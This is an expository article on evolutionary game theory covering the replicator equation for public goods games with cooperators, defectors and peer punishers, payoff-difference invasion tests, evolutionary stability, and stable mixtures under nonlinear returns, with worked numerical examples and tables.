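# Replicator dynamics of public goods games in well-mixed populations and the payoff-difference test for invasion

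## The public goods game and the replicator equation

A public goods game models a group whose members can each contribute to something that benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing. Shared defence, group hunting and irrigation channels have this structure, and in each case people are tempted to enjoy the benefit and leave the work to others. Economists and psychologists run the game in laboratories with real money. Theorists also use it to work out which behaviours spread through a large population when people copy whoever is doing well, or when the better-off leave more offspring. This work belongs to evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that grew out of biology in the 1970s and whose standard tool is the replicator equation. Under this equation, a behaviour becomes more common while its payoff is above the population average and less common while its payoff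 is below it, so most questions about the model can be answered by comparing payoffs.

### Payoffs inside one group

Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund (2004), in *The Dynamics of Public Goods*, give an example. An experimenter hands ten dollars to each of six strangers and invites them to put some of it into a common pool. The experimenter then triples the pool and divides it equally among all six, whether or not they contributed. If everyone puts in the full ten dollars, the pool grows from 60 to 180 dollars and each player leaves with 30. If one player contributes nothing, the pool grows from 50 to 150 dollars and each player gets 25, so the five contributors leave with 25 dollars and the sixth player, who kept the original ten, leaves with 35. If nobody contributes, everyone leaves with ten.

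A player who contributes a dollar gets back only fifty cents, because the dollar is tripled and split among the six players. Each player therefore ends up with five dollars more by keeping the ten, whatever the other five do. If all six keep their money, each ends up with twenty dollars less than if all had contributed.

In general a group has N players, a contribution costs c, and the multiplication factor is r. Theorists count payoffs as gains or losses relative to the starting money. In a group with n contributors,

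- a defector (someone who takes part without contributing) earns rcn/N;
- a contributor earns rcn/N − c.

Within any one group, a defector earns c more than a contributor. But a player who decides to contribute also adds one to n and gets rc/N of the contribution back, so the net cost of contributing is κ = c(1 − r/N), which in the example is five dollars rather than ten. The game is a dilemma when 1 < r < N, because the group gains from each contribution when r > 1 and the contributor loses when r < N.

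Many models add punishment. After the contributions, each peer punisher, who has also contributed, fines every defector in the group β and pays γ per fine. Cooperators contribute but do not punish, so they benefit from the discipline that punishers impose without paying for it. They are usually called second-order free riders, as in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*. Hauert and colleagues also allow a fourth type, which punishes others for not contributing but does not contribute itself. They call it paradoxical, and many later models drop it.

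### Averaging over random groups

What a player earns depends on the company, and in a well-mixed population the company is a matter of chance. The population is very large, and each group of N is a random sample from it. Let x, y and w be the shares of cooperators, defectors and punishers, with x + y + w = 1. From the point of view of one player, each of the other N − 1 members is a cooperator with probability x, a defector with probability y and a punisher with probability w, independently of the rest. The chance of meeting exactly i cooperators, j defectors and k punishers is then

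(N − 1)! / (i! j! k!) · xⁱ yʲ wᵏ.

The expected payoff of a type is the sum, over all possible groups, of its payoff in each group times the probability of being in that group. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) uses such a sum for a game with three types, and complicated games require one.

Here there is a shortcut, because every co-player adds a fixed amount to a player's payoff regardless of who else is present. On average (N − 1)(x + w) of the co-players contribute, and each contribution is worth rc/N to everyone in the group. The benefit that a player can expect from the others is

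B = (rc/N)(N − 1)(x + w).

A contributor also pays the net cost κ. A defector expects to meet (N − 1)w punishers, and a punisher expects to meet (N − 1)y defectors. So, as Hauert and colleagues derive them, the three expected payoffs are

- cooperators: B − κ
- defectors: B − (N − 1)βw
- punishers: B − κ − (N − 1)γy

The same B appears in all three lines because random sampling gives every type the same co-players on average. Random sampling also explains why the payoff gap between unpunished defectors and cooperators is κ, although inside any mixed group it is c. A cooperator's group contains, on average, one more contributor than a defector's group, namely the cooperator, and the extra rc/N accounts for the difference between c and κ.

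In a finite population of M players, a cooperator cannot meet itself, so it meets slightly fewer cooperators on average than a defector does. Sigmund, Hauert and colleagues (2010), in *Social Control and the Social Contract*, calculate the averages for sampling without replacement. The correction to the infinite-population calculation is proportional to 1/M.

### From copying to the replicator equation

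Write xᵢ for the share of any one type, Pᵢ for its expected payoff, and P̄ for the population's average payoff, which is the sum of all the payoffs weighted by the shares. The replicator equation is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(Pᵢ − P̄).

One way to derive the replicator equation is to start from how individuals learn. Now and then, each player compares payoffs with one other person, picked at random from the whole population. If the other person earned more, the player switches to that person's type with probability s times the payoff gap, where s is a constant small enough to keep the probability below one. Otherwise, the player keeps their current type.

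The rest is bookkeeping, which Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics' *Mean Dynamics*, a chapter of an online textbook, sets out as inflow minus outflow. Take two types i and j, and suppose that i earns more. The player who reconsiders is of type j with probability xⱼ and looks at someone of type i with probability xᵢ, so players move from j to i at the rate s·xᵢxⱼ(Pᵢ − Pⱼ). Nobody moves the other way. If j earns more, the same expression turns negative and gives the rate of loss. It is therefore the net flow from j to i in either case, and adding up over all types j gives

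dxᵢ/dt = s·xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ(Pᵢ − Pⱼ) = s·xᵢ(Pᵢ − P̄).

The last step uses only the fact that the shares add up to one. The constant s affects how fast the population changes but not the path it follows, so theorists absorb it into the unit of time.

People rarely see the average payoff of a strategy; they see what somebody earned on one occasion. With N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator grouped with three other contributors earns 1.4, and a defector grouped with only one earns 0.6, so some defectors will copy cooperators. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, shows by an elementary argument, which he admits is not rigorous, that the replicator equation still holds for groups of any size. Since the probability of copying is proportional to the difference between the two observed payoffs, the lucky and unlucky encounters average out, and the net flow depends only on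 the difference between the two expected payoffs. This fails for other learning rules, which lead to other equations.

The economist Karl Schlag gives a reason for copying in this way in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1994). He considers a player who knows little more than the range of possible payoffs and who sees one other player's action and result in each round. He looks for rules that never lower the player's expected payoff, whatever the game and whatever the others are doing. Copying anyone who did better fails this test. Suppose a safe action always pays 1, while a risky one pays 2 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. The risky action averages −0.8, but it usually pays more, so players who copy every better result will drift towards it. If they instead copy in proportion to the payoff difference, switching to the risky action is proportional to 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and switching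 back is proportional to 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. The net switching towards the safe action is proportional to 1.8, the difference between the two average payoffs. Schlag proves that a proportional rule of this kind is the best of those that pass his test. His players meet in pairs and come in two kinds, such as buyers and sellers, so his result is a good motivation for using the rule in public goods games but doesn't quite prove it is best there.

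The rule is still the usual starting point. *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment* (2025) applies it to the same three types in a game where the return on contributions changes with the state of the population.

The equation came from biology and does not require learning. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, assumed that individuals keep one strategy for life and pass it to their offspring, and that payoff measures the rate of reproduction. If the numbers of type i grow at the rate Pᵢ per head, the whole population grows at the average rate P̄, and the share of type i grows at the difference, Pᵢ − P̄. For example, if a type grows by 3 per cent a year in a population growing by 5 per cent, its share shrinks by about 2 per cent a year. Taylor and Jonker mentioned switching to successful strategies as an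 alternative mechanism, but they derived the equation from births. According to *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009), Schuster and Sigmund later named the equation, following Richard Dawkins's use of the word "replicator". Theorists who study human cooperation mostly have the copying version in mind, in which people switch to successful strategies. The mathematics is the same, but measuring a payoff in dollars is very different from measuring one in surviving children.

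The replicator equation depends only on how far each type's payoff is from the average, so adding the same amount to everyone's payoff changes nothing, as Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) note in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. B is such an amount, because every type enjoys the public good equally. However large the public good is, it therefore has no direct effect on which type spreads. A type with a share of zero also stays at zero, since there is nobody to copy. The equation can describe the growth of a rare type only after the modeller has introduced it.

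### Cooperators against defectors

With only two types the equation becomes simpler still. Let x be the share of cooperators and 1 − x the share of defectors. The average payoff is xP_C + (1 − x)P_D, so the cooperators' distance from it is (1 − x)(P_C − P_D), and

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D).

The factor x(1 − x) is positive whenever both types are present, so the direction of change depends only on the sign of the payoff difference. For a given payoff difference, change is fastest when the two types are equally common and slows towards zero as either becomes rare.

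In the basic game without punishment, the payoff difference is (B − κ) − B = −κ at every x. Cooperators therefore decline from any starting point, even though each player would earn (r − 1)c if all cooperated and nothing if all defected. If r were larger than N, κ would be negative and cooperation would take over completely, as *First carrot, then stick* notes for the same model. Because the difference does not depend on x, the linear game cannot favor contributing at some compositions of the population and defecting at others.

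The equation dx/dt = −κx(1 − x) has an exact solution, in which the ratio of cooperators to defectors, x/(1 − x), equals its initial value times e^(−κt) at time t. With N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, κ is 0.4. If nine players in ten cooperate at the start, the ratio begins at 9 and the population changes as follows.

| Time | Share of cooperators | Cooperators' payoff | Defectors' payoff | Average payoff |
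|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 1.76 | 2.16 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 0.549 | 0.92 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.142 | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 15 | 0.022 | −0.35 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.003 | −0.39 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Defectors earn exactly 0.4 more than cooperators throughout, but both payoffs fall as cooperation declines. By time 10 a defector earns 0.34, far less than the 1.76 that a cooperator earned at the start. Every player who switched raised their own payoff at the moment of switching, yet the population's average payoff fell by more than four fifths. The average payoff is always (r − 1)cx, so it falls in proportion to the fraction of cooperators, x.

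Cooperators lose their majority at about time 5.5. Starting with 99% cooperators only delays this to about time 11.5. Single-game payoffs range from −0.4 for a lone cooperator to 2.4 for a defector among four contributors, a difference of 2.8. If players copy as fast as the proportional rule allows, each player therefore has 2.8 chances to reconsider per unit of time, and cooperators in the first case lose their majority after about fifteen chances per player.

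### The others-only version

In some papers, contributors get nothing back from their own contributions. Each contribution is multiplied and split equally among the other N − 1 members. In a group with n contributors, a defector then earns rcn/(N − 1) and a contributor earns rc(n − 1)/(N − 1) − c. In the six-player example, a contribution of ten dollars still becomes thirty, but now each of the other five players receives six dollars and the contributor receives none. If everyone contributes, everyone still comes out twenty dollars ahead, but the net cost of contributing is now the full c, whatever the group size.

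Sigmund and colleagues prefer the others-only version because the dilemma then holds for every r above 1, even when r exceeds N. This matters most when players can decline to take part and groups vary in size. If a share of each contribution returns to the contributor, the net cost in a group of S participants is c(1 − r/S). With r = 3 and only two participants, this is −c/2, so contributing raises a player's own payoff. A model with many small groups therefore includes some games that are not dilemmas, and any cooperation it produces may come from those. The others-only version rules this out, which makes it the harder test. The self-returning version, however, matches the standard laboratory design, where the experimenter splits the pool among everyone, and Hauert and colleagues use it to study voluntary participation.

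The choice of game matters less when group size is fixed. The payoff difference between cooperators and defectors is −c instead of −κ, so cooperators vanish along the same path, but two and a half times as fast with the numbers in the table. The thresholds do change, however. For a population of punishers to resist a rare defector, the expected fine (N − 1)β must exceed κ in one version and c in the other. With N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, the fine per punisher must therefore exceed 0.1 or 0.25, respectively, so a reader comparing two papers has to check which game each one uses.

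### Reading a triangle diagram

With three types, the shares of two determine the third, so researchers usually draw each state of the population as a point in an equilateral triangle, as Traulsen and Hauert (2009) explain in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*. (Two types need only a line, and four need a tetrahedron.) Each corner stands for a population of one type, and each edge for mixtures of only two types. A type's share at any point is the distance from the edge opposite its corner, divided by the triangle's height. A population with equal shares of the three types lies at the centre, and one with 50 per cent cooperators lies halfway between the cooperators' corner and the opposite edge.

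Curves with arrows show how the population changes under the replicator equation. A curve that starts on an edge stays on it, and every corner is a rest point, because an absent type cannot reappear. By a common convention, filled circles mark stable rest points and open circles mark unstable ones. On the edge that joins cooperators and defectors, all arrows point to the defectors' corner, which is the two-type result above.

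At an interior point, the three payoff formulas determine the direction of change. This example keeps N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, sets the fine at β = 0.6 and its cost to the punisher at γ = 0.2, and uses a population with 50 per cent cooperators, 30 per cent defectors and 20 per cent punishers. Then B = 0.6 × 4 × 0.7 = 1.68. Cooperators earn 1.68 − 0.4 = 1.28, defectors earn 1.68 − 0.48 = 1.20, and punishers earn 1.28 − 0.24 = 1.04. The average is 1.208. Multiplying each type's distance from the average by its share gives the rates of change: +0.036 for cooperators, −0.002 for defectors and −0.034 for punishers. The arrow at this point runs almost parallel to the edge between punishers and cooperators, towards the cooperators' corner. The defectors' share falls slightly, because their expected fine of 0.48 is a little more than the κ = 0.4 they save by not contributing. The punishers' share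 falls much faster, which reduces the expected fine. Once their share drops below one sixth, the expected fine is smaller than κ, defectors earn the most of the three, and the arrow turns towards the defectors' corner.

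## How payoff differences decide which strategy can invade

Near a corner or edge of the triangle, where one type is almost absent, a single payoff comparison determines whether that type becomes more common. For example, theorists can tell without solving the replicator equation whether a few punishers would spread among defectors.

### Growth from a very small share

Suppose that type i is absent and the population is at a rest point. The types that are present, called the residents, must then all earn the same, because a resident type with an above-average payoff would be spreading. Their common payoff is the average, P̄. Now let type i appear with a tiny share ε. The replicator equation gives

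dε/dt = ε(Pᵢ − P̄).

The newcomers change the composition of the population, and so change both payoffs, but only by an amount proportional to ε. Since the payoff difference is already multiplied by ε, the correction is of order ε². Small shifts among the residents have an equally minor effect for the same reason. Write λ for the value of Pᵢ − P̄ at the residents' own composition. Then

dε/dt = λε + much smaller terms,

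and while the newcomers are rare, their share follows ε(0)·e^(λt). If λ is positive, type i invades. If λ is negative, the residents repel it. If λ is zero, the leading term vanishes and the smaller terms decide.

The number λ is an eigenvalue, the rate at which a small disturbance in a particular direction grows or shrinks. At a rest point on an edge of the triangle, one eigenvalue describes movement along the edge, where only the residents' shares change. The other, which Hofbauer and Sigmund call the transversal eigenvalue, describes movement off the edge into the triangle. It equals λ because the share xᵢ of the absent type changes at rate xᵢ(Pᵢ − P̄). While xᵢ is zero, changing the other shares leaves this rate at zero, but a small increase in xᵢ changes it by Pᵢ − P̄ per unit. At a corner, two types are absent, so both eigenvalues are transversal.

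The test assumes that the residents' shares have stopped changing. If the shares cycle instead, *Permanence via invasion graphs* (Hofbauer and Schreiber, 2022) uses the newcomer's growth rate averaged over the cycle. The test also assumes that the newcomers are rare enough not to disturb the residents but numerous enough for chance effects to average out. In a finite population, a single mutant can die out by chance even when λ is positive.

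### What a rare player meets

In a well-mixed population, a rare newcomer is almost always grouped with N − 1 residents. If newcomers make up one in a thousand of the population and groups have five members, the chance that a newcomer's group includes another newcomer is about 0.4 per cent. The payoffs newcomers earn when grouped together therefore hardly affect their average payoff.

*Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) gives a compact form of this test for games with two types. Let d_k be what a player gains by contributing instead of defecting when k of the others contribute. The values d_0 to d_(N−1) form the gain sequence. Their average over random groups is the gain function g(x), which equals the contributors' payoff minus the defectors' when a share x of the population contributes. Every co-player defects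 at x = 0 and contributes at x = 1, so g(0) = d_0 and g(1) = d_(N−1). A rare contributor therefore spreads among defectors if d_0 is positive, and a rare defector spreads among contributors if d_(N−1) is negative. The terms in between matter only if d_0 or d_(N−1) is zero. If d_0 is zero, the largest remaining part of g(x) near x = 0 is (N − 1)x·d_1, so the sign of d_1 determines whether contributors spread. If d_1 is also zero, the sign of d_2 does. The same rule applies near x = 1, working back from d_(N−1). In the linear game without punishment every term is −κ, so neither end term is zero.

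Since only the first or last term counts, a high payoff among residents doesn't by itself prevent invasion. With the parameters that Hauert and colleagues use for their game with punishment (N = 5, r = 1.5, c = 4, γ = 1 and β = 2, which make κ = 2.8), cooperators among themselves earn (r − 1)c = 2 each, and defectors among themselves earn nothing. But a defector who joins four cooperators shares equally in their contributions and receives a fifth of 1.5 × 16, or 4.8, which is more than the 2 that a cooperator earns among cooperators.

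By the same logic, cooperators do worse than defectors in a population made up almost entirely of defectors. A lone cooperator gets back 1.2 of the 4 it contributes and so loses 2.8, while defectors earn slightly more than zero on average. Five cooperators in one group would each earn 2, but random sampling almost never puts five together when cooperators are rare.

### The invasion table

With three types, there are six cases in which one type could invade a population made up entirely of another. All six follow from the expected payoffs of the three types, with the residents' share set to one.

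| Residents | Newcomer | Residents earn | Newcomer earns | Growth rate λ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | Defector | 2 | 4.8 | κ = 2.8 | Invades |
| Defectors | Cooperator | 0 | −2.8 | −κ = −2.8 | Repelled |
| Defectors | Punisher | 0 | −6.8 | −κ − (N − 1)γ = −6.8 | Repelled |
| Punishers | Defector | 2 | −3.2 | κ − (N − 1)β = −5.2 | Repelled |
| Cooperators | Punisher | 2 | 2 | 0 | Tie |
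| Punishers | Cooperator | 2 | 2 | 0 | Tie |

A punisher does worse among defectors than a cooperator does, because it pays for four fines on top of its contribution. The fines cost each of the four defectors 2, but almost all defectors are in other groups, where nobody fines them, so the fines barely change the defectors' average payoff and don't help the punisher spread. Raising β therefore leaves λ for the rare punisher unchanged. β matters only when punishers are common, and with these numbers a population of punishers keeps defectors out as long as β exceeds κ/(N − 1) = 0.7.

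Neither punishers nor defectors can invade the other when rare, so the edge between them is bistable. Setting their payoffs equal gives a threshold of (κ + (N − 1)γ)/((N − 1)(β + γ)) = 6.8/12, or about 57 per cent punishers. Above this share punishers take over, and below it defectors do.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive the same two entries by a different method in *Punishment in bipartite societies*. For a uniform population where a contribution costs 1, they calculate the eigenvalues of the matrix of first derivatives at each pure state. These eigenvalues combine 1 − r/N, which is κ when c = 1, with N − 1 times either the fine or the cost of fining. They also find that the mixed state between the two pure states is unstable, as it must be when both pure states repel invaders.

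The ties in the last two rows arise because punishers and cooperators behave identically when there is nobody to punish. Higher-order terms don't break these ties, since the two types earn the same in every mixture of them, and every such mixture is a fixed point of the replicator equation.

Hauert and colleagues' paradoxical type, which punishes without contributing, invades cooperators at the same rate as an ordinary defector, 2.8, because there is nobody to punish. Among defectors, it pays for four fines and declines at the rate 4. In the others-only version of the game, κ becomes c = 4 and the rates in the first four rows become 4, −4, −8 and −4, so none of their signs change.

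When the residents are a mixture, the newcomer's payoff has to be averaged over the groups that the mixture produces. A defector who enters a population of cooperators and punishers grows at the rate κ − (N − 1)βw, where w is the punishers' share, so it invades if fewer than 35 per cent of the residents punish. *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics* (2026) gives each strategy in a pairwise game a bonus that depends on its own share of the population and disappears when that share is zero or one. In a single-type population, neither residents nor newcomers receive the bonus, so it does not change the result of the invasion test. In a mixed population, the residents receive the bonus and the newcomer does not, which makes the mixture harder to invade. Checking only single-type populations would therefore miss the difference between the games with and without the bonus.

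### Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

A rest point is a Nash equilibrium if and only if none of its transversal eigenvalues λ is positive, as Hofbauer and Sigmund point out. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a large population, this means that no strategy, present or absent, earns more than the residents do. The residents at a rest point all earn the same, so only an absent strategy can earn more, and it does so exactly when its λ is positive.

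By this criterion, a population of cooperators is not a Nash equilibrium, because defectors invade it. A population of defectors is a strict Nash equilibrium, because any player who deviates gets a lower payoff. A population of punishers is an equilibrium but not a strict one, because a player who stops punishing gets the same payoff. Hofbauer and Sigmund state that strict equilibria are stable under the replicator equation and that every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, but that a Nash equilibrium can be unstable. These results were originally proved for pairwise games and extend to payoffs from larger groups.

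Biologists use a stricter concept, the evolutionarily stable strategy, for populations that newcomers cannot enter. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973 for contests between two animals. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it does better against itself than any alternative does against it. If an alternative does equally well, the resident strategy must do better against the alternative than the alternative does against itself. This second condition is needed because, after a tie, the two strategies' payoffs can differ only in the rare encounters with newcomers.

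*Multi-player matrix games* (Broom, Cannings and Vickers, 1997) extended the definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy to groups of any size. The extended definition first compares the payoffs of the two strategies when all N − 1 co-players are residents. If the payoffs tie, it compares them with one newcomer and N − 2 residents as co-players, then with two newcomers, and so on until the payoffs differ. When the newcomers' share ε is small, the first difference outweighs all later ones, because the probability of having k newcomers among the co-players is proportional to εᵏ.

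In a two-player game, each player has only one co-player, so having one newcomer among the co-players is the same as having only newcomers. These cases differ in larger groups, where testing how newcomers do only among themselves can give the wrong answer. Suppose that groups have three members, that the residents are defectors, and that the gain sequence is 0, −1, 5. A lone contributor breaks even, a contributor with one other contributor loses 1 by contributing, and a contributor with two others gains 5. The gain function is −2x(1 − x) + 5x² = x(7x − 2), which is negative when contributors are present but make up less than two sevenths of the population. Defectors are therefore evolutionarily stable, because the first nonzero gain in the sequence is negative. Checking only groups made up entirely of contributors would wrongly suggest that contributors can invade.

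Hofbauer and Sigmund call this share of two sevenths an invasion barrier. Evolutionary stability protects a population against newcomers whose share is below the barrier, but doesn't determine what happens above it. A population of punishers lacks even this protection against cooperators, because the two types earn equal payoffs at every level of the comparison. Broom and Rychtář (2016), in *Nonlinear and multiplayer evolutionary games*, describe how a newcomer can then spread by drift, as chance alone changes the shares.

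When the residents are a mixture, all the strategies in it earn the same against it, so ties are unavoidable. A mixed strategy therefore always has to pass the comparison with one newcomer, and Broom and colleagues show that in ordinary cases this is enough. In games with two types, this means the slope of the gain function must be negative at the mixture.

In a two-player game, an evolutionarily stable mixture of all strategies attracts every population in which they are all present. This need not hold in larger groups. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* describes three-player games with two strategies where a mixture and a pure strategy are both stable. The population's starting composition determines which one it reaches, so showing that the mixture is stable does not show that the population will reach it.

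The replicator equation can lead a population to a point that is not evolutionarily stable. Broom and Rychtář discuss a pairwise game with three strategies in which it leads every mixture to one such interior point. Newcomers who each randomise between strategies in the right proportions can invade there, but if each newcomer has a fixed strategy, the differences in their payoffs soon change the proportions and the invasion fails. The payoff test for absent types covers only types with fixed behaviour, so a modeller who wants to allow for randomising players has to add them as separate types.

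### Invading, taking over and raising the average payoff

A positive λ means that a strategy grows when rare, but it does not imply that the strategy will replace the residents or that anyone will be better off if it does. The public goods game has examples of almost every combination of these outcomes.

Defectors who enter a population of cooperators grow, take over, and reduce the average payoff from 2 to 0. Each cooperator who enters a population of defectors raises the average payoff, but the cooperators' share of the population shrinks at the rate 2.8.

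Punishers cannot invade a population of defectors, but they take over if their share passes 57 per cent. The average payoff across all types is (r − 1)c(x + w) − (N − 1)(β + γ)wy, where the last term is the payoff that punishers and defectors lose through fines. If punishers replace one in a hundred defectors, the average falls from 0 to about −0.1. If they take over, it rises to 2.

A strategy can invade successfully and still die out. In a three-player game that Broom and colleagues construct, the population begins with strategy 1, strategy 2 invades, and the two settle into a stable mixture. A third strategy then invades the mixture. As it spreads, it changes the balance between the other two, and the population ends up with strategy 2 alone. Broom and colleagues compare the third strategy to a catalyst. A λ calculated at the mixture would correctly predict the third strategy's invasion,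 but not what happens afterwards.

In that game the average payoff never falls as the shares change under the replicator equation. Broom and colleagues assume that all members of a group receive the same payoff, as hunters might when they divide a kill equally. Under this assumption, a strategy that earns more than the average also raises the average as it spreads. In the public goods game, members of the same group receive different payoffs because only some of them contribute. This inequality allows a strategy to spread even though it lowers everyone's payoff.

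### Mutual invasion and stable mixtures

Let x be the share of type A in a population of types A and B, and let D(x) be A's payoff minus B's. A mixture of the two types is a rest point if D is zero there. It is stable, so the two types can persist together, if D changes from positive to negative as x increases through that point. A's share then grows when it is slightly below the rest point, where D > 0, and shrinks when it is slightly above, where D < 0. If D changes from negative to positive, a small disturbance grows and the population moves away from the mixture.

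Suppose there are only two types and each can invade the other. Type A grows when rare, so D(0) is positive, and type B grows when rare, so D(1) is negative. Since D is continuous, it must change from positive to negative somewhere in between, so there is at least one stable mixture. Both types therefore persist from any mixed starting point, because the share of each rises whenever it gets close to zero.

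*How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) gives a simple case. Members of the public have a payoff advantage c_P when they are rare among disruptors, and disruptors have an advantage c_A when they are rare among the public. If x is the public's share of the population, the public's payoff minus the disruptors' is c_P(1 − x) − c_A·x, which is zero at x = c_P/(c_P + c_A). If c_P is twice c_A, any mix of the two settles at two thirds public and one third disruptors.

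In larger groups, D need not be a straight line, and there can be several equilibrium mixtures. Broom and Rychtář give a four-player example, from earlier work by Bukowski and Miękisz, with the payoff difference −(x − ¼)(x − ½)(x − ¾). It is positive at x = 0 and negative at x = 1, so each type can invade the other. The mixtures at x = ¼ and x = ¾ are stable, and the one at x = ½ is unstable. If both types are present at the start, they will coexist in proportions that depend on the starting point.

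Two types that can each invade the other will coexist, but they can also coexist when one of them cannot invade from rarity, provided that it starts above some threshold share. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (Johnson and Hastings, 2022) makes this point about ecological communities, where some species need a minimum density to grow. It also describes cases in which mutual invasion is not sufficient for coexistence, because an invader grows at first and the residents later exclude it. Ecologists call this "the resident strikes back". It cannot happen with two types under the replicator equation, because the population is described by a single share, and a share that rises from near zero would have to fall back through values at which it is known to rise. Ecological models track the abundance of each species as well as the proportions, so the population can return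 to exclusion by a different route.

The test proves less when there are three types, because two types may coexist stably without the third and still be open to invasion by it. In the model of anti-democratic behaviour, the public and the disruptors form a stable mixture when there are no defenders, and a separate calculation at that mixture is needed to tell whether defenders can invade. Even then, a positive growth rate describes only what happens near the mixture, as the catalyst example showed.

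Types may fail to coexist stably even if each can be invaded when it is alone. In the game of rock, scissors and paper, each type loses to one of the others, so the population can be invaded at every corner of the triangle. Near each corner, one rare type grows at rate b while the other shrinks at rate a. Each type therefore shrinks near one corner and has to recover near the next. In Hofbauer and Sigmund's example, a is 1 and b is 0.55, so recovery is slower than decline. The population circles ever closer to the edges, and each type nearly vanishes in turn. If b were greater than a, the population would spiral inwards to a stable mixture of all three types. When the rates differ between corners, this happens if the product of the three growth rates exceeds the product of the three rates of decline. The payoff differences have the same signs in both cases, so the outcome depends on their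 sizes.

Hofbauer and Schreiber worked out when the signs of the payoff differences alone are enough to show that all types persist together, meaning that from any start with all of them present, no share stays close to zero in the long run. They draw a graph of all the combinations of types that can persist without the others, with an arrow from one combination to another if invasions could lead from the first to the second. All types persist together if the arrows never form a loop and each combination can be invaded by at least one missing type. Rock-paper-scissors fails this test because its arrows form a loop. The game with punishment fails because neither cooperators nor punishers can invade a population of defectors, so some populations that start with all three types end up with only defectors.

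Their theorem also assumes that a missing type's growth rate has the same sign at every state where a given set of residents can persist. Pairwise games satisfy this assumption under the replicator equation, but games in larger groups can violate it. In the four-player example above, a third type might earn more than the residents at the mixture with one quarter of type A and less at the mixture with three quarters. Hofbauer and Schreiber cite a similar case from ecology, in which a second predator can invade when the first predator and its prey fluctuate in a stable cycle but not when they are at their unstable equilibrium. If a group game has several resident mixtures, the payoff difference has to be calculated at each one.

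## Stable mixtures of contributors and defectors under nonlinear returns

In the linear game, each contribution adds the same amount to the pool, so defectors earn κ more than cooperators at every composition. For many shared goods, the value of one more contribution depends on how many others contribute. One sentry's alarm can protect a whole group, and a hunt that fails with two hunters may succeed with three. In such cases, the payoff difference varies with x and may change sign between 0 and 1.

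### Counting sign changes

Suppose that each member of a group with j contributors receives the benefit B(j), and that contributing costs c. A player who contributes when k of the others do raises the number of contributors from k to k + 1. The gain sequence is therefore

d_k = B(k + 1) − B(k) − c, for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1,

and the gain function is its average over random groups:

g(x) = Σ_k [(N − 1)! / (k! (N − 1 − k)!)] · xᵏ (1 − x)^(N−1−k) · d_k.

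As before, a mixture is at rest where g is zero, and stable if g changes from positive to negative there.

In groups of six or more, g can have degree five or higher, and no general formula gives its zeros. Peña and colleagues show that the signs of the gains often make solving g = 0 unnecessary. The signs settle the two invasion tests and limit how many mixtures can be rest points. The number of these mixtures equals the number of sign changes in the sequence of gains, or is smaller by an even number. Zeros in the sequence don't count as changes, and a point where g touches zero without crossing it counts as two mixtures.

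The rule follows from the way g is built. Mathematicians call such an average of coefficients a polynomial in Bernstein form. Dividing it by (1 − x)^(N−1) and writing t = x/(1 − x) for the ratio of contributors to defectors turns it into an ordinary polynomial,

Σ_k [(N − 1)! / (k! (N − 1 − k)!)] · d_k · tᵏ.

Each coefficient has the same sign as the corresponding gain, and t runs from 0 to infinity as x runs from 0 to 1. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of positive zeros of a polynomial, counted with multiplicity, equals the number of sign changes in its coefficients or is smaller by an even number.

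Suppose the gains change sign once, from negative up to k = a to positive afterwards. Dividing the polynomial by tᵃ does not affect its sign. As t grows, the negative terms now shrink in size or stay constant while the positive terms increase, so the sum rises and crosses zero exactly once. Each further sign change allows at most one more crossing. The number of crossings can fall short of the number of sign changes only by an even number, because the first and last gains fix the sign of g at the two ends.

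The possible outcomes with up to two sign changes are:

| Signs of the gains, in order | Mixtures at rest | Where the population goes |
|---|---|---|
| All − | None | Everyone defects |
| All + | None | Everyone contributes |
| + then − | One, stable | To the mixture |
| − then + | One, unstable | Everyone defects or everyone contributes, depending on the start |
| −, +, − | Two or none | Everyone defects, or, from a high enough start, a stable mixture |
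| +, −, + | Two or none | Everyone contributes, or, from a low enough start, a stable mixture |

When the gains change sign twice, their signs alone don't determine whether the mixtures exist. In the pattern −, +, −, the average g may stay below zero because random groups rarely have a number of contributors at which the gain is positive. If the largest value of g is positive, there are two mixtures, and the one with more contributors is stable. If it is zero, the two merge into a single unstable one. For +, −, +, the same test applies to the smallest value of g, which must be negative for two mixtures to exist, and the one with fewer contributors is stable.

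The shape of the benefit often reveals the pattern of sign changes without calculation. If each further contribution adds less than the one before, the gains fall and can change sign only once, from + to −. If each adds more, the gains rise and can change sign only once, from − to +. The biologist Uzi Motro reached the same conclusions in 1991 with a longer argument. If returns first accelerate and then diminish, the gains rise and then fall, so they change sign at most twice. Peña and colleagues point out that g inherits these shapes from the gains, so in this last case it has only one maximum to check.

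### Diminishing and accelerating returns

*Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas* (Hauert, Michor and colleagues, 2006) describes diminishing and accelerating returns with one parameter, ω. The first contributor in a group creates a benefit b = rc, which all N members share equally. The second creates ωb, the third ω²b, and so on. Returns diminish if ω is below 1 and accelerate if it is above 1, and ω = 1 gives the linear game. Yeast secreting an enzyme to break down food outside the cell is an example of diminishing returns. The first producer may save its neighbours from starving, while further producers add food that the neighbours can barely use.

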